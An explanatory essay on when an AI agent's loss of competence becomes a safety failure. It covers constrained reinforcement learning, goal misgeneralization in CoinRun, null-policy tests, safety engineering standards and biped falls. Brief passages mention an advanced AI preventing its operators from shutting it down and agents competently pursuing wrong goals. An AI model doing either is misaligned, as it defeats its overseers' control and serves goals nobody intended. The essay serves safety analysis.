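# When an AI system's incompetence is a safety failure: fail-safe and fail-dangerous environments

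## The claim that incompetence is the milder failure

An AI agent, a system that chooses actions and carries them out, can lose its skill in conditions that its training did not cover. It may stall, which means it stops doing anything effective, or act erratically, which means it keeps acting but its actions no longer serve any goal. Several well-known AI safety papers treat both as the milder way to fail, on the grounds that a broken agent gets little done while a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do a great deal of damage. But how mild a stall is depends heavily on where it happens.

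Coco Robotics runs small wheeled robots that carry restaurant orders along city sidewalks. In the summer of 2026, a cluster of them stood on a sidewalk in Chicago's Lincoln Park, and residents complained about the traffic jam, CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*. On 15 January 2026, another Coco robot stopped on a railroad crossing in Miami. According to a witness quoted in Fox Business' *SEE IT*, it sat there for about 15 minutes, long enough for a passing delivery driver to alert the company, before a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt, but The Straits Times notes in *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* that a train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, and that anything left on active tracks can endanger the crew. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure, so the Miami case doesn't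 show how learned behaviour breaks down. The comparison is still useful because the robots stood still in both cities.

### Reward, cost and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, has a vocabulary for this difference. The score is the *reward*. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, or *state*, is its *policy*. Researchers who care about safety add a second number, the *cost*, which counts harm, and a *cost limit*, the amount of harm they will allow. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which for a single kind of cost is

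$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ and $c$ are the reward and the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the cost limit. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible, on average, while keeping the average total cost at or below $d$.

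Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each meal it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision, with a cost limit of 0.01. (These numbers are illustrative and ignore the discount.) A robot that has stopped on a quiet sidewalk earns no reward and incurs no cost. A robot that has stopped on a track in front of an oncoming train also earns no reward, but it incurs a cost of 1, a hundred times the limit. Reward alone doesn't distinguish these two failures. In the formula, cost depends on the state as well as the action, so an agent can incur cost even when it issues no commands.

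*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the limit in this formula applies to the expected cost over many runs, so it does not prohibit individual violations. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter constraint that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a driverless car and whatever is around it. A *safety failure* can therefore mean that either the expected cost or the actual cost exceeds the limit.

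Either way, the cost that matters is the one incurred in the environment where the agent operates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates its problem this way, evaluating both reward and cost under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. A policy that stayed within its cost limit throughout training can exceed it in another environment. A difference between the training conditions and those the agent now faces is usually called *distribution shift*.

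### Which goes first

Under distribution shift, an agent may lose its competence before its safety, or the reverse. People care about the order because losing competence might limit the harm an agent can do. If competence fails first, the agent becomes ineffective before other failures can have much effect. If safety fails first, the agent is for a time as skilled as ever, with nothing to keep it within its limits.

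In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that advanced AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment (roughly, the fit between what they pursue and what people want) will fail to carry over along with their capabilities. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution, a common analogy in this debate, provides no evidence for such a turn, and Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, summarizes the optimistic case as the claim that a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can guide an AI's actions in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation to begin with. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy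 and supervision the AI will have.

"Safety" in this debate mostly means having the right goal, which is narrower than keeping cost within a limit. The Miami robot shows the difference, since nothing was wrong with its goals. Experimenters can record reward and cost separately as conditions change, and so study the order of failure without settling any question about goals. But most people's vocabulary for the subject comes from work on goals.

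### Two kinds of generalization failure

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail under distribution shift. In a *capability generalization failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

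To make "keeps its skills" precise, Langosco and colleagues adapt a test that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. The test compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One, with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is that something pursuing a goal produced the path. The other, with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is that a mechanical rule produced it. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its paths. They checked this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, it gave about 0.07.

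That definition doesn't include how much harm a failure causes. It sorts low-reward behavior only by whether the agent's path is coherent, so an agent that blunders off a cliff and one that stands still on a lawn end up in the same category.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a slightly different definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It covers any learning system, not only those that learn from reward, and it requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do that task well. If an agent heads purposefully for the wrong place but could not have done the intended task either, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

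Work since these two early papers has used the distinction in various ways. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the kind of shift that matters for goals as one from training, where the true goal and a proxy for it almost never diverge, to deployment, where they mostly do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes competence, and proves that a training process which may return any "robustly capable" agent that does well in training can return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the pair as two dimensions, the validity of an agent's targets and its competence at reaching them. It argues that a single repair, making the agent better at judging which targets are feasible, reduces both failures, which is a reason not to think of them as wholly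 separate problems.

The most consequential reworking may be that of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a language model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias, and incoherent behaviour as variance. The researchers repeatedly gave models from 2025 the same multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but there was weaker evidence that they were less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like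 industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the supposedly milder failure is also the more common one, so it matters more how much harm it does.

### What the argument gets right

Langosco and colleagues briefly and cautiously argue that goal misgeneralization *might* be more dangerous than a capability failure. They reason that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas a capability failure brings only the risk of accidents.

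There are good reasons to think incompetence is the milder failure. Skill adds to the outcomes an agent can bring about, so the worst a skilled agent can do is at least as bad as the worst an incompetent one can do. Skill also helps an agent get past obstacles, including some that are there for safety. Langosco and colleagues mention an advanced system that prevents its operators from shutting it down. A stalled robot does not do that, and anyone who reaches it in time can carry it away.

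Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) hold a version of the same view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They separate misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realizing it. Their example of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that causes an outage by overloading a transmission line it does not know needs maintenance. They judge severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already works well where there is no adversary. They also say that "severe harm" is a very high bar, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, so mistakes could kill many people and wreck many machines without meeting it. One of their remedies for mistakes is to avoid deployment where the stakes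 are extreme, which seems to concede that the harm a mistake causes depends largely on the setting.

So the argument compares worst cases. It is sound as a claim about how bad things could get, but it doesn't settle how bad a loss of competence will be in a particular place, since "accidents" include failures both on a sidewalk and at a railroad crossing.

The same gap appears in the main example of Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper. Their agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training it learned to follow an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They conclude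 that goal misgeneralization can be significantly worse than incompetence, since doing nothing or acting at random would usually earn a reward of 0 or 1. That is true in this world because the spheres stay where they are and penalties come only from touching the wrong one, so an agent that stands still is about as safe as it could be.

### Death and getting stuck in CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character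 dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps. An agent that dies on step 20 therefore earns the same zero reward as one that stands still for all 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always by the right-hand wall, then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else. The agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles on the way. They had learned to go right, which in training had always taken them to the coin. Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin's position was random, and found that randomizing even 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin.

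For that experiment they plotted how often two outcomes occurred. In goal misgeneralization, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. In "failure of capability", as they define it, "the agent dies or gets stuck". Grouping death with getting stuck is reasonable for their purpose. They wanted to show that an agent can fail while its skills stay intact, so they needed to count the runs in which the skills were missing, however those runs ended.

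Death is a destructive outcome and getting stuck is an inert one, so a chart that adds them together cannot support any claim about how dangerous incompetence is. The chart also cannot show which failure comes first under shift, because Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on the shifted levels. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows an inert failure in one level, where a trained agent jumps up and down on the spot and never goes to get the coin to its left.

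Three years before Langosco and colleagues, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) had already separated catastrophic failures from acceptable ones in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. In a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only hazard, they classed falling into the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure, even though the game gave both the same reward of −5. They also trained agents on small grids with one goal square and one lava square. On unfamiliar grids, the agents that failed to reach the goal often walked into the lava instead of timing out. The lava never moves, so standing still is harmless on those grids, and the damage came from erratic action.

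An agent in CoinRun cannot always stay safe by standing still. Kenton and colleagues observe that it can jump and land in the lava several steps later, with no way to avoid it once in the air. In their version of the game, an agent that loses its skill on solid ground can stay there unharmed until time runs out, but one that loses it over the lava will die whatever it does next. The game and the loss of skill are the same in both cases. What features of an environment turn lost competence into harm?

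## How to test whether doing nothing is safe

One way to find out is to cut off the agent's commands and watch what the environment does without them. The *null policy* is the rule "issue no action". From a starting state $s$, its expected cost is

$$J_c(\text{null};s)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

This is the cost sum from the constrained Markov decision process, but it starts from a state the tester picks and stops after $T$ steps. If $J_c(\text{null};s)\le d$, the environment is *fail-safe* from $s$; otherwise it is *fail-dangerous* from $s$. The test takes little work in a simulator. The tester puts the agent in state $s$, blanks its commands, adds up the cost, and repeats, without having to judge the agent's goals.

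The effect of "no action" depends on what the agent's outputs control. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the available actions usually include "taking no action", most often represented by all zeros. Zero torque lets a robot arm sag, while zero velocity makes it hold its position. The standard for industrial motor drives distinguishes between ways of stopping, which Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* lists. *Safe Torque Off* withholds the power that produces force, while *Safe Stop 1* slows the motor down before withholding that power. Safe Torque Off is close to a null policy, but Safe Stop 1 requires some control, so somebody has to make sure that it still works when the agent fails.

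### A still floor and a moving belt

Suppose a robot is on a straight strip of floor, 5 cells from a drop on one side and 5 cells from safety on the other. At each step it tries to move one cell towards safety and succeeds with probability $q$, which represents its competence. A distribution shift, such as moving from the dry floor it trained on to a wet one, lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6. A fall carries a penalty of 1, nothing else is penalised, and there is no discount. The limit on the expected penalty is 0.1, so the robot may fall in at most 10% of runs.

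On a still floor, a failed step leaves the robot where it was. Each cell takes $1/q$ attempts on average, so the whole trip takes $5/q$, which rises from 5.6 steps to 8.3 as $q$ falls. The robot gets slower but cannot fall at any value of $q$. If it stalls completely, it stays in place forever at a cost of 0.

Now put the same robot on a belt that runs towards the drop, so that a failed step carries it one cell the wrong way. (A successful step still gains one cell, with the belt's motion included.) Let $h(k)$ be the chance that it eventually falls when it is $k$ cells from the drop. Then $h(0)=1$, $h(10)=0$, and in between

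$$h(k)=q\,h(k+1)+(1-q)\,h(k-1).$$

Rearranging gives

$$h(k)-h(k+1)=r\,\big[h(k-1)-h(k)\big],\qquad r=\frac{1-q}{q},$$

so each cell the robot gains lowers its risk by $r$ times as much as the cell before it did. The five reductions between cell 5 and cell 10 add up to $h(5)$, and the five between cell 0 and cell 5 add up to $1-h(5)$. Each reduction on the safe side is $r^5$ times the one five cells nearer the drop. Hence $h(5)=r^5\,[1-h(5)]$, or

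$$h(5)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{q}{1-q}\right)^{5}}.$$

With $q=0.9$, the ratio $q/(1-q)$ is 9, its fifth power is 59,049, and the robot falls about 0.002% of the time. With $q=0.6$, the ratio is 1.5, its fifth power is about 7.6, and the robot falls 11.6% of the time, which exceeds the limit. The robot stays within the limit only if $q$ is above about 0.61. If the robot stalls completely, the belt carries it over the edge in five steps, so the null policy has a cost of 1.

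The same loss of competence adds about three steps on the floor but causes a safety failure on the belt. The null-policy test correctly predicts both outcomes, even though the robot with $q=0.6$ has lost only part of its skill.

### What can change the verdict

Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the agent's current state as well as its environment. One cell from the drop, even the robot with $q=0.9$ falls 11.1% of the time. The CoinRun agent in mid-air over lava is a similar case. A tester who tries only the usual starting position will miss these dangers. The states worth testing are those the agent is likely to be in when it loses its skill, and a distribution shift may well take it to states it seldom visited in training.

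The null policy tests what happens when an agent stalls, but not when it acts erratically. Suppose the robot on the still floor moves one cell in a random direction at every step. It starts halfway between the drop and safety, so it reaches the drop first in half of all runs, while under the null policy it never does. The lava grids of Kenton and colleagues are also safe for an agent that stands still but not for one that moves at random. Checking for erratic action therefore requires running the test again with random commands or, better, with the commands that the agent actually issues under the shift.

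Whether doing nothing is safe also depends on what counts as harm. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for safety engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) allow analysts to count a failed mission or poor performance as a loss, alongside death and injury. If a delivery company counts late dinners that way, every long stall becomes a safety failure, and the company can no longer distinguish lost competence from lost safety. Definitions can also be too narrow. Krasowski and colleagues observe that researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal or passive safety", which leaves out unavoidable violations that other agents cause. Under a rule like that, a cyclist riding into a stopped robot might not count as a safety violation.

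Finally, the test needs a long enough time horizon. On the belt, the null policy costs 0 for the first four steps and 1 on the fifth, so a four-step test would miss the danger. A discount factor can also hide it. If the drop is 100 cells away and $\gamma=0.95$, the fall is still certain, but discounting reduces its cost to about 0.006, well under the limit of 0.1. A sensible horizon is at least as long as it takes for somebody to come and help, which on the crossing in Miami would have included the train's arrival.

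### When a simple backup is enough

In many fail-dangerous environments, the null policy breaks the limit but a *fallback policy*, a simple backup behaviour that takes over when the main agent fails, stays within it. The standard example is pulling a car over, which aims for a state engineers call a minimal risk condition. These environments form a middle class between those where a stalled agent needs no help and those where no simple backup is good enough. In the most demanding class, safety depends on the agent staying competent until the danger has passed. Roboticists call a state non-viable if no policy starting from it can prevent the harm.

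In the belt example, suppose the robot has a simple backup controller that succeeds 90% of the time even on the wet floor, and that takes over whenever the main agent, now at $q=0.6$, drifts to within 2 cells of the drop. This happens in about 27% of runs. The robot then falls in 1.2% of those runs, so the overall chance of a fall drops from 11.6% to 0.3%. If the backup takes over one cell later, the robot falls in 11.1% of the runs where it takes over. The overall chance of a fall is still only about 2%, but the chance from the state where the backup takes over is already above the limit.

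Much of the theory of safe learning assumes that something like this backup exists. Krasowski and colleagues survey methods that check each action before the agent carries it out. An action passes only if it keeps the system within its safety specification and every state it might lead to still has at least one action that would pass. One family of methods replaces any action that fails the check, either with a random action that passes or with the output of a failsafe controller. They write that the failsafe controller is the only feasible choice in complex situations where time is short. They compared the families on a balancing pendulum and a small drone, both of which fall if left uncontrolled. All the methods kept the machines safe, and replacing actions gave the best performance on average across five learning algorithms. But none of these methods apply without a model that covers everything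 in the environment that matters for safety.

In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) explicitly assume that the learner starts out knowing a *baseline policy* whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. They argue that it needs this because a learner that knows nothing about its environment will sooner or later try something harmful. At first their algorithm follows the baseline, with a few random actions mixed in. Once its estimates are accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is safe, it may try any policy whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, stays under the limit. They defend the assumption on the grounds that many industries already have working solutions, such as rule-based driving, and describe the assumption as widely adopted in the field.

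The null policy can serve as a ready-made baseline in a fail-safe environment, as long as it leaves some margin, but in a fail-dangerous environment someone has to build the baseline. Every episode in Huang and colleagues' setting begins in the same state, and the baseline is safe when the agent follows it from there. That doesn't guarantee that an agent can safely switch to the baseline partway through an episode, from whatever state it had reached when it lost its skill. In the belt example, a difference of one cell can determine whether the switch is safe.

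### What the worst case leaves out

With costs defined this way, the argument that a skilled agent with the wrong goal is the greater danger becomes a one-line inequality:

$$\max_{\pi}\,J_c(\pi;s)\ \ge\ J_c(\text{null};s).$$

The inequality follows from the definition of a maximum, so no experiment could overturn it. The left side is the maximum over all policies, including the null policy and any erratic one, so it can't be smaller than the value for either. An agent skilled enough to carry out any policy can therefore do at least as much harm as one that stalls, from every state of every environment.

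The inequality is also weak. On the belt, both sides equal 1, because the worst a malicious expert can do is go over the edge, and a stalled robot does that anyway. On the still floor, the expert's side is 1 and the stalled robot's side is 0. The inequality is true in both places, but it gives a reason to prefer incompetence only on the floor.

An agent with a wrong goal also doesn't usually pick the worst policy available. The maximum covers every policy, including many that no plausible training process would produce. For example, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin still dodged the obstacles.

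The inequality also leaves out how often each failure happens. The expected harm from a failure is its frequency times the average harm it causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot stalls at the start of 1 run in 100, and that in 1 run in 10,000 it acquires a wrong goal and heads straight for the drop. Over 10,000 runs on the belt, stalls cause 100 falls and the wrong goal causes 1. On the still floor, stalls cause none and the wrong goal still causes 1. Changing the floor reverses which failure causes more falls, although both failures happen just as often.

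More generally, if a stall does harm $C$ on average and the worst possible outcome does harm $M$, stalls do more expected harm whenever they are more than $M/C$ times as frequent as competent violations. In the belt example, $M/C$ is 1. For an AI system that could harm humanity as a whole, it may be in the billions, and then the decision can reasonably rest mainly on the worst case, as it does in Google DeepMind's approach. For most agents the ratio is far smaller, so their developers need to know how often each kind of failure happens. The results of Hägele and colleagues suggest that incoherent failures will be more common, but they measured errors and did not count stalls.

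### How safety engineers sort failures

Engineers have had to classify failures of control for a long time, and they have not treated inaction as the harmless case. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in a design, is a good example because it is deliberately a worst-case method. The analyst lists the losses and hazards to avoid, draws a diagram of which controller commands what, and then goes through the commands one at a time. For each command, Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which it can be unsafe:

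- The controller does not provide it.
- The controller provides it.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

They state that the list is provably complete. Whether a given entry is a hazard depends on the context, which the analyst must write down. They say engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake. Failing to brake is unsafe as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing, and braking is unsafe during a normal takeoff.

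Here is a table of this kind for a delivery robot's command to drive forward. The two hazards are that the robot is on the track when a train comes, and that it hits or endangers people on the street.

| Where the robot is | Not provided | Provided | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a railroad crossing | Robot does not drive off while it is on the track | Robot drives onto the track as a train approaches | Robot sets off across the track too late to clear it | Robot stops driving before it has cleared the track |
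| On a quiet sidewalk | No hazard | Robot drives at a person standing in its way | Robot sets off before a person has stepped clear | Robot keeps driving past the curb into traffic; stopping too soon is no hazard |

A stall appears under "not provided" if the agent never issues the command, and under "stopped too soon" if it gives up partway. Both are hazards at the crossing but not on the sidewalk. If a robot on the sidewalk blocks a wheelchair user and the analyst counts that as a loss, the first cell of the second row also contains a hazard.

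Erratic action and competent violations both appear mainly under "provided", because the analyst does not ask why the controller acted as it did until a later step. The causes include a broken controller, a flawed algorithm, a false picture of the surroundings, and a correct command that the machine fails to carry out. The Miami robot may belong in the last group, since Coco blamed its hardware.

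STPA is stricter than the null-policy test about backups. Pilots can brake by hand if an aircraft's automatic brake does nothing, but Leveson and Thomas keep "does not brake after landing" in the table because, in the worst case, the backup fails too. An STPA table therefore does not separate the middle class of environments from the most demanding one. STPA also takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. An agent that writes its own commands, as many software agents do, has no such fixed list to analyze. The null-policy test requires checking only one policy, but it covers only the table entries about inaction.

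IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes, divides those systems' failures into safe and dangerous ones. Schneider Electric's summary describes a *safe failure* as one in which the protection triggers when it isn't needed, putting the equipment into a safe state or keeping it there. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* defines a *dangerous failure* as one that could put the system in a dangerous state or make it unable to do its job. For example, a sensor meant to stop a factory press when a hand comes near fails safely if it stops the press for no reason, but dangerously if it lets the press come down on the hand.

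This works for the press because a stopped press is safe. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* points out more generally that nobody can classify a component's failure without knowing what the safety function is meant to achieve. Suppose 90 of every 100 failures of a delivery robot's emergency stop are unnecessary stops. The *safe failure fraction*, the share of failures that are safe, is 90% on a quiet sidewalk. It is at most 10% on a railroad crossing, where those 90 stops leave the robot in the path of a train. A safety rating worked out for one environment can therefore be badly wrong in another, even though the part, its faults and their rates are the same.

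IEC 61508 also has four safety levels, each of which limits how many dangerous failures per hour the whole protective system may have, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. The worst-case inequality does not include this rate. The 2010 edition of the standard's definitions predates modern learning agents, but a draft of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions that cover artificial intelligence.

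### Is doing nothing a neutral baseline?

The null-policy test gives inaction a special role, and people who have tried to define harm formally would object to that. In everyday speech, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and "otherwise" has to mean something. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, fill the gap with a *default action* $\bar a$. If the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

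$$h(a,x,y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a})-U(a,x,y)\big\}\ \Big|\ a,x,y\Big],$$

where $U$ measures how well off the person is and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default would have produced. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. With "no treatment" as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10%: half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

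If the agent takes the default action, the difference inside the brackets is zero and so is the harm. So if the default is to do nothing, a stalled agent always counts as harming no one, whether it stops on a sidewalk or on a railroad track. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise this objection to the medical example in *Quantifying Harm*. A hospital that treated no patients would harm none of them by this measure, and would score better than one that used Treatment 2.

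They replace the default action with a *default utility*, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. If the default is that the patient recovers, Treatment 1 does harm the 16% of patients who die after it and whom Treatment 2 would have saved. Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, gives a simpler example, in which a diner leaves without tipping. Doing nothing plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

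Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be "do nothing". If clinical guidelines call for Treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, the natural default is Treatment 1. Assuming the cure works independently of whether the patient would have recovered anyway, a patient who dies untreated had a 60% chance of being saved, and the formula counts that as harm. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the natural default is not treating, so the harm is zero, though they add that the failure to help may still be reprehensible. They also argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues finds harm where there is none and is impractical to compute in complex settings. The two groups are closer on inaction than the exchange suggests, since both hold that it can be harmful and both let the user choose what to compare it with.

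The null-policy test avoids the hospital problem because it subtracts nothing from the cost of inaction. It adds up that cost on the same scale as for any other policy and compares the total with $d$. A robot stalled on the belt incurs a cost of 1 even if everyone agrees that stalling is the default behavior for robots.

Part of the objection still holds. Choosing the cost function and the limit involves a judgement about what people are entitled to expect, much as the tip does. The total also includes harm that the agent had nothing to do with. If the cost function counts injuries to local residents, a delivery robot standing beside a burning house is in a fail-dangerous environment, and the same is true of an object that cannot act at all. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about objectives that, like a cost function, depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome.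 Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some distribution shift after which an agent that optimizes it may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions.

It helps to run two comparisons alongside the test. Comparing the null policy with a competent policy shows how much of the harm skill could have prevented. On the belt, skill could have prevented nearly all of it, since a stalled robot always falls and a competent one almost never does. Beside the burning house, it could have prevented none, because the robot has no means of putting out a fire. Comparing the stalled agent with no agent at all shows whether its presence created the danger. The train in Miami would have hit nothing if the robot had not been on the crossing, whereas the patient would have died even if the passer-by had not been there.

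Comparing an agent with having no agent gets harder once people rely on it. Beckers and colleagues consider a golfer who decides not to give a friend a set of clubs, which harms nobody. If the friend is his caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, they think it plausible that the golfer does harm the caddy. People who have depended on a machine for years may have given up whatever they used before, so being without the machine could harm them.

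## Legged robots that fall when control stops

When an agent's commands stop, gravity, momentum and friction still act on its body. This is usually harmless for a wheeled robot. If a delivery robot's motors go dead while it is rolling along a level sidewalk at 1.5 m/s, and friction slows it by 1 m/s every second, it stops after 1.5 seconds, a little over a metre further on. A two-legged robot can be on the floor about a second after its commands stop, even if it was standing still, because gravity increases any lean that the controller does not correct.

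### How fast a biped falls

Roboticists estimate the speed of a fall with a model called the *linear inverted pendulum*. It puts the robot's whole mass $m$ at one point, at a fixed height $h$, on a weightless leg that touches the ground at a single spot. Let $x$ be the horizontal distance between the mass and that spot. The leg pushes along its own length. To hold the mass at height $h$, the vertical part of the push must equal the weight $mg$, which makes the horizontal part $mgx/h$. The mass therefore accelerates away from balance at

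$$\ddot{x}=\frac{g}{h}\,x=\omega^2x,\qquad \omega=\sqrt{g/h}.$$

Friction on the wheeled robot opposed the motion. This force acts in the direction of the lean and grows with it. If the mass starts at rest with an offset $x_0$, then

$$x(t)=x_0\cosh(\omega t).$$

For $h=0.9$ m, $\omega$ is about 3.3 per second, and an offset of 1 cm grows to 10 cm in about 0.9 seconds. Starting ten times closer to upright, with an offset of 1 mm, adds only another 0.7 seconds.

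The deadline for fixing a fault comes earlier than that. As long as its feet stay where they are, a robot can only move the point $p$ on which it pushes, and only within the soles. Pushing at $p$ changes the equation to $\ddot{x}=\omega^2(x-p)$. Now define $\xi=x+\dot{x}/\omega$, which roboticists call the *capture point*. Differentiating gives

$$\dot{\xi}=\omega\,(\xi-p).$$

Once $\xi$ passes the toes, it exceeds every $p$ the robot can reach, so it keeps growing whatever the ankles do. For a robot that starts at rest, $\xi=x_0e^{\omega t}$. With a starting offset of 1 cm and 10 cm of sole in front of the ankle, $\xi$ passes the toes after 0.7 seconds, when the body has moved only 5 cm. A fault detector therefore has to catch the fault from a slight lean, early enough for the correction to take effect.

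After that the robot has to step. Suppose it can put its toes 50 cm ahead in 0.4 seconds. The capture point reaches 50 cm after about 1.2 seconds, so the step must start within 0.8 seconds. Being able to step that far adds less than a tenth of a second to the time the robot has to react.

The model assumes that the legs still hold the body up. If the motors produce no torque, the knees fold as well, and a free fall from 0.9 m takes only 0.43 seconds. Some legged robots can stay up without control, though. Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker walks downhill with no motors or sensors. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) cites it as perhaps the clearest case of useful natural dynamics. In simple models, such walkers recover only from rather small disturbances.

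### States from which a fall is certain

The rule about the toes is a small example of what Heim and Spröwitz study in general. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure for all time. From any state outside it, the system fails within a finite time whatever the controller does. A companion paper, *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018), calls those states "doomed to fail".

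Their example is a running model, a point mass that bounces along on a springy leg. At the top of each hop, its state is the share of its energy that is in height, with the rest in forward speed. Its only action is to choose the leg's landing angle, from 0° to 30°. The kernel is the set of states with at least 67.5% of the energy in height. Below that, the runner may manage several more hops, each lower than the last, before it falls, so a robot can be upright and moving when its fall is already certain.

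A biped standing on open floor is inside the kernel, since a controller can keep it upright, but it fails the null-policy test because it falls when control stops. Once it has tipped too far, no backup can keep it up, so a fallback policy meant to keep it standing must act before the robot leaves the kernel.

Heim and Spröwitz also use the kernel to compare robot bodies before choosing a controller. They lay out a grid of 800 states by 800 landing angles, simulate one hop from each combination, and delete those that end in a fall. Then they delete every combination that leads to a state with no surviving angle, and repeat until nothing changes. The states with at least one angle left form the kernel. To measure robustness, they also delete combinations that could lead to a fall if the leg landed up to $\eta$ degrees off the intended angle. This method requires the physics of the body, a definition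 of failure and an error size, but no goal other than staying up.

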